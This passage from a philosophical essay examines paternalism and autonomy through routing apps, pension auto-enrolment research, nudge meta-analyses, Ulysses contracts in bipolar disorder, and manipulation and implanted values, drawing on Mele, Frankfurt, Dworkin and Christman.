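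Residents' complaint, unlike Joan's, is that other people have imposed a burden on them without giving them a say. The app has not misled them or interfered with their choices, since they may not own a phone, and telling every driver the truth would not help them. Drivers impose the same sort of burden when they find a shortcut by themselves, and residents can't expect a veto over who uses a public road. But a town council can decide which streets should carry through traffic, and residents can vote it out if they dislike the result.

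France has tried to give such decisions more force. A decree of August 2022 lets the authorities use a national database, which app companies can consult, to mark stretches of secondary road as unsuitable for taking overflow traffic from main roads. AlgorithmWatch could not yet tell how much this would help. Apps can also be slow to register new traffic rules. When Fremont, California, changed the rules on one of its roads, Waze updated its map quickly, but Google Maps took more than three months to recognise the new sign, KALW (2017) reported.

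## The pension default and choices arranged by others

An employer can make pension saving the default, the option a new employee gets if she does nothing. Unlike a driver who opens a routing app to ask for a route, she may find a pension deduction on her first payslip without having asked anyone about pensions. She can leave the plan whenever she likes.

Automatic enrolment is a standard example of a nudge, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how a choice is presented, so that people predictably choose differently, without removing any option or making it much more costly. Thaler and Sunstein recommend nudges to governments and employers, and call this approach libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because it steers people toward what the planner thinks will be good for them, and libertarian because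 they can still choose otherwise. Some nudges inform people, as a calorie label does. Automatic enrolment works largely because people leave things as they are, and it gives them no argument for saving.

### One company, before and after

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2000; journal version 2001), Madrian and Shea studied the 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages, at a large American health care and insurance company. Before April 1998, new employees had to wait a year, then apply to join and choose how much to pay in and how to invest it. From 1 April, the company enrolled new employees immediately and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a cautious investment much like a savings account, unless they told it not to. They could change the rate or the fund at any time. Under both systems, once employees had worked there for a year, the company added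 50 cents to every dollar they paid in, up to 6% of their pay.

Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year after the change with people hired in the year before it, who could join from the date of the change but had to sign up. When each group had been in the job for three to fifteen months, 86% of the later group and 37% of the earlier group were in the plan. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the earlier group had been free to join for only three months. But a year later, only 49% of the earlier group had joined.

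The employer's choice of contribution rate and fund mattered almost as much. Of the people it enrolled automatically, including those who opted out, 61% were still paying the default 3% into the default fund. Only 1% of earlier employees had picked the same combination. Participants' average contribution fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Because so many more people joined, the average across all employees still rose, from about 2.7% to 3.8%. But Madrian and Shea estimate that around 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at some other rate, and were paying 3% because the company had picked it. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes a passage from the published article about simulations in which, after a few years, people who keep the default may have less in total than they would under a plan that makes them decide.

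Automatic enrolment also brought in the people who had been least likely to join. Participation among the lowest paid rose from 13% to 80%, and the gap between black and white employees shrank from over 20 percentage points to 7. The lowest paid were the most likely to keep the company's settings. Of those earning under $20,000, 74% kept them, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000.

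Madrian and Shea think procrastination was the main reason for the earlier group's low participation. Employees who had to sign up kept joining for years, which suggests that many had been meaning to. Most of the automatically enrolled employees who wanted to leave did so in the first month, and hardly anyone left later. If someone wants to save but keeps putting off the form, automatic enrolment corrects how she pursues that end without changing the end.

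Procrastination doesn't explain everything, though. Some people hired under the old rules joined the plan only after the company had begun putting new employees into the money market fund. They had to choose their own fund, yet they were much more likely to choose that one than colleagues who had joined the plan earlier. Madrian and Shea think the most plausible explanation is that they took the default as the company's advice.

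### How much of the saving lasts

American law now requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol employees automatically, and countries including Britain, Italy and New Zealand have national schemes for automatic enrolment. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, asked how much these policies add to retirement saving in the long run. They studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

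Automatic enrollment and automatic yearly increases in contributions appeared to raise saving by 2.6% of income on average, if one projected from the first year in the job, as early studies did, and assumed that most people would accept the increases. The fullest estimate was 0.6%. People who weren't automatically enrolled caught up over time by raising their own contributions. In a larger set of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase. Many people left before their employer's matching money became theirs to keep, and departing employees withdrew 42% of balances in cash.

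Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms are a small sample, but they report that in one pension administrator's records of more than two million people, 40% of those leaving a job cashed out everything. So cashing out when leaving a job, at least, is not limited to these firms.

This makes automatic enrolment less useful than it first seemed, but also less alarming to anyone who feared that employers could determine how much their staff save over their lifetimes. It is harder to infer people's wishes from the withdrawals. A woman who empties her account on leaving may never have wanted the savings, or she may have been glad of them and then needed the money for rent between jobs. She may also find it hard to resist taking cash she can easily withdraw. Choi and colleagues suggest making the savings from old jobs harder to withdraw. That might work, but it would no longer be a nudge,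 because it would take away an option.

Choi and colleagues cite a study in which automatic enrolment also increased unsecured debt, which offset about 20% of the extra pension saving. In the same study, automatically enrolled workers were less likely to get into financial distress, so the debt doesn't show that the default hurt them overall.

### The size of the average nudge

Researchers disagree much more about nudges in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effects from over 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium by the usual convention. But journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this, and the average fell to 0.04. The evidence was inconclusive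 for nudges that change the structure of a choice, as defaults do. Maier and colleagues also acknowledge that some nudges might well work, because effects varied so much.

*Meaningless Means #1* (2022), a Data Colada blog post, objects to both averages because they combine things that have little in common. The largest effect on food choices came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta on some days and customers ate more pasta on those days. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, was surprised to find it in the collection and said that it hadn't involved a nudge. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the corrected average is close to zero only because the statistical model assumes that true effects spread evenly around their average. About nine in ten of the observed effects were positive, so this assumption implies that many nudges backfired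 and went unpublished. The published data can't show whether those nudges exist.

A better way to avoid the problem is to look at trials that were reported whether or not they worked. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American nudge units, which test nudges for governments. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication.

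These trials left out changes to defaults, which seem to have larger effects. *When and why defaults influence decisions* pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though several found no significant effect and two found negative effects. Selective publication may have inflated that figure too. Averages matter less for pensions, because we have direct evidence of what happened when particular firms changed the default.

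### Better off in whose judgement?

Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". This limit on paternalism rules out enrolling staff in a pension because the managing director admires thrift. The employer has to help them get what they themselves want, so it can correct their means but not their ends.

But people's judgement may depend on the default. Suppose two sisters, Carmen and Lucia, take the same job on $30,000 a year, Carmen just before the company starts automatic enrolment and Lucia just after. Carmen never fills in the form to enrol. A year later Lucia is pleased to have saved $900 and has hardly missed it, while Carmen is pleased that she spent the money on driving lessons. Neither is confused, and neither would have had much of an opinion if asked beforehand. Madrian and Shea mention one way this can happen, the endowment effect,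 in which people tend to value a thing more once they own it. If Carmen and Lucia will each approve of whatever the company does, the company can't use their approval to choose a default.

Perhaps we should ask what the sisters would want if they made no mistakes, but the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this idea in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They think that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a rational agent with settled preferences, inside a faulty psychology that distorts them. The policymaker's task is then to work out what the inner agent wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply that psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent. Someone may want different things in different settings without reasoning badly.

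Even if both sisters understood compound interest and had all the willpower they wanted, that wouldn't settle how much a woman of 25 should give up for herself at 70. It's hard to say which of them is mistaken, because Lucia may care more about old age since she can see her account growing, and Carmen may care more about this summer since she has the money in her purse.

Sunstein answered Sugden in a 2018 comment on the phrase "as judged by themselves". In many cases, he says, people have clear preferences beforehand and the nudge helps them, as a sign helps someone looking for the station. In many others, they know they lack self-control and welcome help. He concedes that in some cases people would be content with either outcome, or the nudge itself produces the preference they have afterwards. In those cases the phrase doesn't give a single answer, and he suggests we might look directly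 at people's welfare, or at what informed people select when they have to make an active choice.

He seems to be right about the procrastinators. An employee who has been meaning to join since spring has an ordinary preference that she would state if asked, and we can help her act on it without believing in an inner rational agent. But his suggestions are less help with Carmen and Lucia. Looking directly at their welfare means someone else decides how much their old age should count, which "as judged by themselves" was meant to prevent. The choices of active savers aren't a safe guide either. At Madrian and Shea's company, the most common contribution among employees who had signed up for themselves was 6%, and they put most of the money in shares. They also tended to earn more than the people who hadn't signed up, and may have had fewer debts.

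The standard can still rule out some defaults. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023) describes a firm that enrolled employees at 12% of pay by default. The firm matched none of the first 12% an employee saved, then matched the next 6% dollar for dollar. An employee willing to save 12% of her pay would usually want to save more to get some of the match, and someone less keen on saving would usually want to save less. So the default was probably wrong for most employees, however much they valued saving for retirement.

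### When some default is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging often point out that an employer can't avoid setting a default for people who don't reply, because leaving them out of the pension plan is also a default. Similarly, a surgeon describing an operation must begin with either the 90% of patients who survive or the 10% who die, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival figure. Defenders argue that since the employer and the surgeon can't avoid influencing people, choosing the influence deliberately isn't manipulative.

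The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation replies with the story of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some people, but that doesn't excuse pushing his rival out on purpose.

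This reply defeats the argument as it stands, but it doesn't show that a deliberate default is like the shove. Jones pushed harder than the crowd made him, and he did it to get the job at his rival's expense. Suppose instead that the train brakes, Jones has to lean on somebody, and he takes care not to lean on a man with his arm in a sling. That choice is also deliberate, but nobody would mind it. An employer that must start people at some rate, and picks the one it honestly believes will suit most of them, is more like Jones in this second case. Choosing the rate at random would show its staff no more respect. So if a default is unavoidable, employees can't object just because their employer chose it on purpose, but they can still object to its reasons or to how hard it made opting out.

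The philosopher Thomas Douglas raises a further difficulty in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* (2022). The defence is that a nudge only replaces one non-rational influence with another. But coffee already affects people's moods, and moods probably affect how much they save. If an employer added a harmless drug to the office coffee to make everyone thriftier, the drug would also only replace one non-rational influence with another. Some readers may decide that the drug is acceptable, but most would probably give up the defence.

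Pension defaults may be avoidable, since an employer can require every new employee to say yes or no to enrolling before her first payday.

### Easy to refuse, and worth explaining

The philosopher Yashar Saghai proposed a different test in *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013). An influence preserves freedom of choice only if it is easily resistible, meaning that the person can notice it and resist it with little effort if she doesn't want to go along. She doesn't have to notice it, but her circumstances mustn't make noticing or resisting it hard.

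At the company Madrian and Shea studied, membership of the plan seems to have passed this test. Leaving was a simple decision, and about 15% of new employees left within a month. Moving to a better rate and fund was harder, since the company offered fifteen rates and nine funds, and some young employees may not have known what a mutual fund was. After fifteen months, 57% of the participants the company had enrolled still had both the default rate and the default fund. A default can therefore be easy to leave but hard to adjust, especially for someone who has never invested.

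Whether an influence is resistible also doesn't depend on whose end it serves. Suppose an airline's website adds £4 of insurance to every booking unless the customer unticks a box. Anyone who sees the box can untick it in a second, but the airline ticked it to earn the commission, and few people who missed it would say the tick made them better off. The default therefore fails Thaler and Sunstein's standard. An employer that hid the opt-out form from people who would later be glad of their savings could pass that standard, but would fail Saghai's test.

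Thaler and Sunstein also borrow from the philosopher John Rawls the principle that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. This is close to the publicity test, and automatic enrolment can easily pass it. An employer might write, "We have enrolled you because many people mean to join and never get round to it." Someone who had been putting off the form would have no reason to leave the plan after reading this, and someone who didn't want to save would know to opt out.

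The 3% rate is more awkward to explain. Once she qualifies for matching, an employee on $30,000 gets $450 a year from the company if she stays at 3% and $900 if she pays in 6%, so a low default saves the company money. Nothing in the study suggests that this was the motive, and 3% was the usual default at other firms. But if it had been, the company could hardly have said so to employees who were taking 3% as its advice. Their complaint would be much like that of a driver whose app presents a detour for other people's benefit as the best route for her. Even a company with no such motive could tell employees in the letter that 3% is only a starting rate and that they need to pay in 6% to get the full match.

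Requiring an active choice avoids some of these problems. The employer no longer relies on anybody's inertia, and Carmen and Lucia each have to decide whether to save. But a cleaner starting her second job may not want to spend an evening comparing nine funds, and Sunstein has argued it can be paternalistic to make people choose when they would rather not. The form will influence her too, if only because it has to list the funds in some order. And the employer still needs a rule for people who never return the form.

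An employer could also treat the two decisions differently, by asking each employee whether she wants to save and then putting those who say yes into a sensible fund unless they choose another. Whether to give up some pay this year for old age is largely a question about ends, on which Carmen and Lucia may reasonably differ. Most people who have decided to save just want a suitable fund and are happy for someone who understands funds to pick it.

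## Ulysses at the mast and paternalism by request

A new employee who lets her employer pick her pension fund can change it whenever she likes. Ulysses, the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*, gave his crew much more power over him. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he plugged his men's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast and row past the island. He had told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. When he heard the song, he signalled to them to untie him, but two of them got up and tightened the ropes.

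The crew used force on Ulysses while he demanded to be freed, but they did not impose their own ends on him. They wanted to get past the island alive, and the simplest way to do that was to put wax in his ears as well as their own. They used the rope only because he wanted both to hear the song and to get home. If they had decided that the song wasn't worth the risk and forced wax into his ears, he would have reached home just as safely, but they would have overruled one of his ends.

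### Which Ulysses is the author?

This assumes that Ulysses spoke for himself when he gave the order and no longer does at the mast. He could object that he gave the order before he knew how beautiful the song was. People sometimes learn from experience that they were wrong about what they wanted. A woman who has sworn never to have children may change her mind after a month of looking after her nephew, and friends who held her to her oath would not be helping her.

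Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age, he does ask. He can explain why he now thinks the plan was naive, and he isn't ill or under a spell. If his wife refuses, she enforces the young man's end against an older man who has thought about it and given it up. She may still feel bound by her promise, but it is hard to say that she leaves her husband in charge of his life.

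Ulysses has a better claim to bind himself. The song takes away his ability to weigh it against everything else he cares about, and his wish to stay lasts only as long as he can hear it. He knows this will happen and gives an order for it, giving up his freedom only while the ship rows past the island. John Stuart Mill thought the law should not let people sell themselves into slavery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism interprets his argument as protecting long-run autonomy by restricting it now. The same argument supports Ulysses, because a brief restriction protects his freedom for the rest of his life.

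The conflict is harder when the earlier self will never come back. Suppose a woman in the early stages of dementia writes that she wants no antibiotics once she can't recognise her children. Three years later she no longer recognises them, spends her days happily in the garden, and catches pneumonia. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) summarises a debate that bears on her case. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished critical interests, which only a competent person can have, from experiential interests, such as enjoying a garden, and gave priority to the critical ones. Rebecca Dresser replied that we may sometimes set aside an earlier instruction if the patient's present life is reasonably pleasant. Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still decide questions about their own well-being.

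Ulysses will be glad within the hour that he was tied to the mast, whereas nobody will thank the doctors for following the teacher's instruction, and she will lose her garden. Dworkin could answer that people care how their lives end, just as they care what happens to their property after they die. They do, but carrying out a will doesn't usually take anything away from someone who is enjoying it.

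### Soft and hard, means and ends

Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Mill's example of the unsafe bridge shows the difference. A man is about to walk onto the bridge, and we can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, even if he means to die, she would let him go. A hard paternalist thinks we may sometimes stop him anyway.

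In his encyclopedia entry on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin separates weak paternalism, which corrects people's means, from strong paternalism, which also corrects their ends. Weak paternalism permits restraining a man who is about to jump out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground. If he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only strong paternalism permits restraining him. The libertarian paternalism behind pension defaults is meant to be weak in this sense.

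The first distinction depends on whether someone is choosing voluntarily and knowingly, and the second on what he has got wrong. If the man who values spontaneity is very drunk, a soft paternalist could hold him back until he is sober, even though he is not mistaken about what happens to people who jump out of windows.

Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, asks whether a person's present judgements are mistaken by a standard from her own point of view, including that of her "true" or "ideal" self, or only by somebody else's standard. Ulysses at the mast is mistaken by his own standard, although the crew might look like strong paternalists because he seems to have a new end. But people can easily abuse the idea of a true self. A mother whose daughter gives up medicine for the trumpet may say that the girl isn't being herself, when the mother just wanted a doctor in the family.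 The crew didn't have to guess what Ulysses wanted, because he had told them.

### What Bob's doctor does wrong

Philosophers also disagree about what makes paternalism wrong when it is wrong. Groll describes a man called Bob who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. His doctor explains that the operation carries little risk and would do him a lot of good. Bob understands this but refuses because he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk. Suppose the doctor operates anyway.

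Seana Shiffrin would say that the doctor has substituted her judgement for Bob's in a matter that is his to decide. In a passage Groll quotes, she says that someone can be paternalistic simply because she thinks she knows better about "what the agent has authority for doing herself". Shiffrin could make the same complaint even if the doctor operated not for Bob's good but because she thought he was being unfair to his wife and that she could judge better than he could what he owed his wife. Shiffrin's account depends on knowing which matters are Bob's to decide. That is easy for an operation on his own body, but harder when, say, he wants to drive home after the stroke.

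For Jonathan Quong, the doctor wrongs Bob by acting on the judgement that he can't be trusted to look after his own interests, even when he has all the facts. She therefore doesn't treat him as an equal. This explains why paternalism can be insulting even when it works. But such judgements are sometimes true. A man who knows he is hopeless with money may agree with everything his sister thinks about his spending and still object if she cancels his credit card.

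Groll argues that the doctor is wrong to treat Bob's will as one consideration among others, even if she takes it very seriously and concludes with regret that the benefits of the operation outweigh it. His refusal should have settled the matter. Van Oosterum points out that Raz's exclusionary reasons work in essentially the same way. A driver should stop weighing whether to cross when a traffic officer raises her hand. Bob's doctor should likewise stop weighing whether to operate once he refuses, though she may still try to persuade him.

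Groll's account also covers a doctor who weighs the risks and benefits, finds that Bob's refusal is just enough to decide against operating, and does not operate. She has done what he wanted because he wanted it. Yet she would have gone ahead if the operation had been slightly safer, so she never left the decision to him. Shiffrin could object to the doctor's attitude as well. Quong's account applies less well to her, since she may think Bob perfectly capable and just give his opinion too little weight.

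Groll thinks his account also does better than the common view that paternalism means acting against someone's will. In his example, Sabina secretly pays off the debts of her friend Ernest. Ernest has never considered that anyone might do this, so she isn't acting against his will, but he would be very upset to find out. In another version, Ernest badly wants her help but hasn't yet asked for it, and she pays without considering whether he would like it. Although she happens to do what he wants, her attitude is still paternalistic.

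All three accounts clear Ulysses's crew. He made the decision, and it was his to make. The crew act on a low opinion of his judgement at the mast, but that opinion is his own, and they treat his order as settling the matter. His signals during the song are more like the wishes of a patient who can't decide competently. Groll remembers hospital meetings at which some clinicians thought such a patient's present wishes counted for nothing, while others wanted to respect them as they would anyone else's. He thinks they count, but only as one consideration. So if Ulysses made it clear that a rope was cutting into his wrist, the crew should move the rope but not untie him.

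### Asking for treatment in advance

Some psychiatric patients want to give orders like Ulysses's. In a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, someone with a severe illness that comes and goes tells clinicians while she is well to treat her during a later episode, even if she refuses. She might ask them to take her to hospital if she has hardly slept for three nights and has started giving her money away. The idea dates from the 1970s. It seems to suit bipolar disorder because severe episodes tend to recur, and people often lose the capacity to decide about treatment during them but regain it as they recover.

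Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) studied what patients think of self-binding directives in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. In autumn 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. When asked whether it was a good idea for a person to want her advance care plan respected during an episode even if she no longer agreed with it, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 10% said probably or definitely no, and 13% chose neither.

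The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Of these people, 463 were in favour, and 89% of the supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Only eight people explicitly mentioned reducing the risk of suicide, although experts usually defend these directives as a way to reduce risk. One supporter, who had already agreed to be detained by staff if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

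Many supporters had experienced what they were asking for. Of those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been through compulsory detention, compared with 25% of opponents. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. The link with trust makes sense, because people who ask to be bound have to rely on others to do it, as Ulysses relied on his crew.

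We can't conclude that 77% of people with bipolar disorder want such a directive. Under 6% of the mailing list responded, even counting carers, and those who gave reasons were mostly white and well educated. The question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. It was also about care plans in general, so someone who wanted doctors to respect her refusal of a particular drug could have said yes. Most people were presumably fairly well when they answered, so the survey mainly shows what people want while they are well. One supporter recalled having very different views during a past detention.

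About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, for instance that they might change their minds and forget to update the plan. One had a controlling family and feared being tied to a plan forever. A few worried that a plan would stop doctors from doing what a patient needed. But 26 said that what people think when they are unwell can still be valid, and 26 said that overriding it could violate their rights or take away their autonomy. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another, who enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, feared that a psychiatrist would press for a plan that covered mania as well as depression.

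Someone who values her mania can refuse to sign a directive, or sign one that covers only depression. So her objection counts more against forcing treatment on people who never asked for it than against directives. But she needs to be free to refuse, and her family or psychiatrist could make that difficult. Gergel and colleagues think concerns about patients' vulnerability may reflect other people's assumptions, partly because so few respondents raised them. That seems hasty, because people under pressure from their families may not mention it, or may not see it as pressure.

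The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish involuntary treatment, but it also says that everyone with a disability has the right to plan in advance. These positions conflict when someone plans her own involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues argue that their results challenge the Committee's view, and the results do show that abolition would deny some patients something they want for the sake of their own autonomy. But patients who support such plans can't consent for those who oppose them.

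The hardest practical question is when a directive should take effect. It does most good early on, before the patient has emptied her bank account, but she may still be able to decide about treatment then. Some proposals would let doctors follow the directive anyway, or would give her long-term values priority over those she has when unwell. Most respondents seemed to assume that doctors would override a patient only once she had lost the capacity to decide, and that the change would be clear. If doctors acted sooner, they would be like the nobleman's wife, holding someone to an old decision although she can still think it through. It seems better to wait until she loses capacity, even though the delay may cost her money or do her worse harm.

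Gergel and colleagues reported in 2021 that mental health laws in some parts of Europe, North America and Australasia had begun to provide for self-binding directives. India and some Australian states and territories have broader laws on advance decisions about mental health care. Louisiana requires a clinician to certify that a patient has capacity when she writes an advance directive about mental health, but not when she writes one about physical health.

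### Keeping Tonya to her resolve

Friends sometimes hold people to their decisions without being asked. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner, though she never asked him to. Suppose she is packing to go back, and he tells her that he took a week off work to help her move and now she is throwing it in his face. She feels guilty and unpacks her bag.

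Few people would say that Irving acted wrongly on balance, but it seems he should have found another way if he could. This is awkward for anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, since he was helping Tonya carry out her own autonomous decision. One reply is that he undermined her autonomy for an evening and strengthened it in the long run. Another is that he did nothing wrong at all, and Cohen, who denies that manipulation is always wrong to some extent, could agree. But suppose when Tonya left, she wrote down everything her partner had done to her, and the list was in Irving's kitchen drawer. If showing it to her would have worked just as well, most of us would think he should have done that instead.

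Renzo's explanation is instead that Irving is still imposing an end of his own on Tonya. Irving makes her happiness his end, but he doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her ends.

But Irving would want Tonya to keep her resolution just as much if he got out the list, and nobody would say he was imposing anything on her. So the objection must be to the guilt trip, not to the end it serves. Renzo could reply that manipulation is what turns having an end for someone into imposing it on her. That may be right, but then it is hard to see what the talk of ends adds to Shiffrin's simpler complaint that Irving took over a decision that belonged to Tonya.

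Renzo's answer fits some friends better than others. Suppose Tonya thought about it for months, with nobody pressing her, and decided to go back. If Irving kept manipulating her, he would be serving his own end, that she stay away, whereas if he argued with her and then unhappily gave up, he would have been serving hers all along.

Or suppose that on the day she left, Tonya had told Irving, "If I ever start packing, make me feel as guilty as you like." He would then be much like Ulysses's crew. She would have chosen both her end and how to pursue it, so Renzo's complaint seems to disappear, even though Irving has the same end and the guilt affects her in the same way. That suggests the problem in the original case was that she hadn't given permission.

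Even with Tonya's permission, guilt is a worse restraint than a rope. Ulysses could think whatever he liked while his men held him, but guilt works by changing what Tonya thinks about. Her partner may also have used it to get her back the last time. If guilt works when Irving uses it, it will probably work when her partner rings, so she would do better to keep the list in her own drawer.

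## Values installed by other people

Tonya had already decided to leave her partner when Irving used guilt to keep her from going back, and Ulysses already wanted to get home when his crew tied him to the mast. Neither Irving nor the crew gave them a new end. But people also shape what others want, and someone who picks up an end from another person may pursue it as eagerly as if she had thought of it herself.

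In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes Ann and Beth, two philosophers in the same department. Ann works every day because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented, but after years of thinking about how she wants to live, she has decided to leave room for other things. The dean wants her to work as hard as Ann. When he can't persuade her, he has psychologists find out what drives Ann and then secretly brainwash Beth into having the same values, removing any that would compete with them. The next Saturday, Beth is eager to get to the library, and when she thinks about her new priorities, she wholly approves of them.

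Thomas Hill described a more ordinary case in *Servility and self-respect* (Hill 2012), first published in 1973. A wife buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see, and willingly moves to a new city for his career. She rarely forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she thinks they matter less than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him. Suppose her parents brought her up to believe that a good wife lives this way.

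Suppose also that nobody threatens the wife and that she could afford to leave. Garnett admits in *Ghost-Written Lives* that this is unrealistic, because most women who enter unequal relationships probably do so for lack of better options. But if that were the wife's only reason, the problem would be her options, and we want to know whether anything is wrong with her desires.

### Approving of one's desires

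Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on her attitude toward it. A smoker may crave a cigarette (a first-order desire) and also want not to act on that craving (a second-order desire). If she lights up anyway, the craving has moved her against her will. But if she is glad to be a smoker and wants to act on the craving, the desire is her own. Frankfurt later added that she must endorse it wholeheartedly.

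By this standard, both Beth and the deferential wife act on desires of their own. Beth wants to work and is glad that she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, the philosopher Andrea Westlund observes that Hill's wife also seems to identify wholeheartedly with her role. Frankfurt accepted such results. In a passage quoted in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then as far as his responsibility goes "it really does not matter how he got that way". He required only that the desire fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology, which the dean could also arrange.

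Whoever installs a desire can also install approval of it. Patrick Todd (2013), in an encyclopedia article on manipulation, imagines neuroscientists who use a chip in Jones's brain to make him want to rob a store. They have read Frankfurt, so they also make him want to have that desire. Jones now robs the store with the will he wants to have, but it seems wrong to say that he does so freely. Values are especially hard to separate from approval. In Mele's sense, valuing something means both being drawn to it and believing it is good, so the dean couldn't have instilled Ann's values in Beth without also making her think well of hard work. Beth's approval of her new values is therefore not independent evidence that they are her own.

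We could ask whether Beth also approves of her approval, but the psychologists could have installed that too, and the same question would arise about each further level of approval. Frankfurt replied that a person can reasonably stop asking once she has committed herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. This answers the charge that stopping is arbitrary, but it doesn't help with Beth, because the dean removed her reservations.

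It is also unclear why second-order desires should take priority. Suppose the deferential wife sometimes wants to go back to teaching and feels ashamed of it. On Frankfurt's account, the shame seems to reflect her own will, and the wish to teach is like an unwanted craving. But her upbringing may have produced the shame, while the wish to teach survived in spite of it. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman therefore proposed that people should bring desires of different orders into harmony, without giving the higher ones authority over the rest.

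Frankfurt's view still has some merit. Ann didn't choose the temperament and upbringing that led her to value hard work, and as Todd points out, it is hard to say why it should matter whether another person or chance put a desire in place. If a fever had left Beth with the same new values, many people would say that she had changed. And if she has lived by those values for thirty years, giving up some and deepening others, it would be odd to tell her that the books she wrote had nothing to do with her. Mele himself accepts that people are sometimes responsible for acting on implanted values.

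None of this excuses the dean, whatever we conclude about Beth thirty years later. Beth had worked out how she wanted to live before he brainwashed her, and he replaced her ends with ones that suited his department. She can complain that he wronged her, which she couldn't say of a fever that had changed her in the same way.

### How the desire got there

Gerald Dworkin also began with second-order approval, but he required that the approval have *procedural independence*: other people must not have produced it by methods that undermine the person's ability to reflect critically, such as hypnosis or subliminal influence. Beth's approval fails this requirement because it came from brainwashing.

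The deferential wife may well meet the condition of procedural independence, which concerns how a person came to approve of her desires and places no limit on what she may want. A nun who has thought carefully about her vow of obedience can therefore be autonomous. The wife's wish to defer could be as much her own as the nun's if her parents taught her by example and conversation, but it probably isn't if they hit her whenever she asked why. Most upbringing lies between these cases, since nearly all parents praise some attitudes and frown at others before a child can judge them. Dworkin recognised that we need to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them, but his examples cover only the clear cases.

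In his early work, John Christman considers a person's desire authentic if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected critically on how it came about. She would be alienated if she judged the desire negatively or reacted to it with a negative emotion such as disgust.

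The difference matters for a man whose father locked him in a room with a piano every afternoon, and who now loves to play. Because he resisted as a boy, the early test counts against his love of music being his own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* mentions this kind of difficulty, in which someone endorses a desire but not how others forced it on him. The later test handles the case well, because he can be angry with his father and still feel that the music is his own.

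The early test seems to do better with Beth, however, because she would certainly have resisted the brainwashing if she had known about it. If someone now showed her the psychologists' invoices, she might be shocked at the dean but still relieved that she no longer wastes her weekends, in which case she wouldn't be alienated from her new values. Christman requires that the person be competent to reflect, and he could say that the brainwashing has distorted Beth's reflection. But she may reason as well as she ever did, only from different values. To say that this makes her reflection defective, we seem to need some other account of why those values aren't hers.

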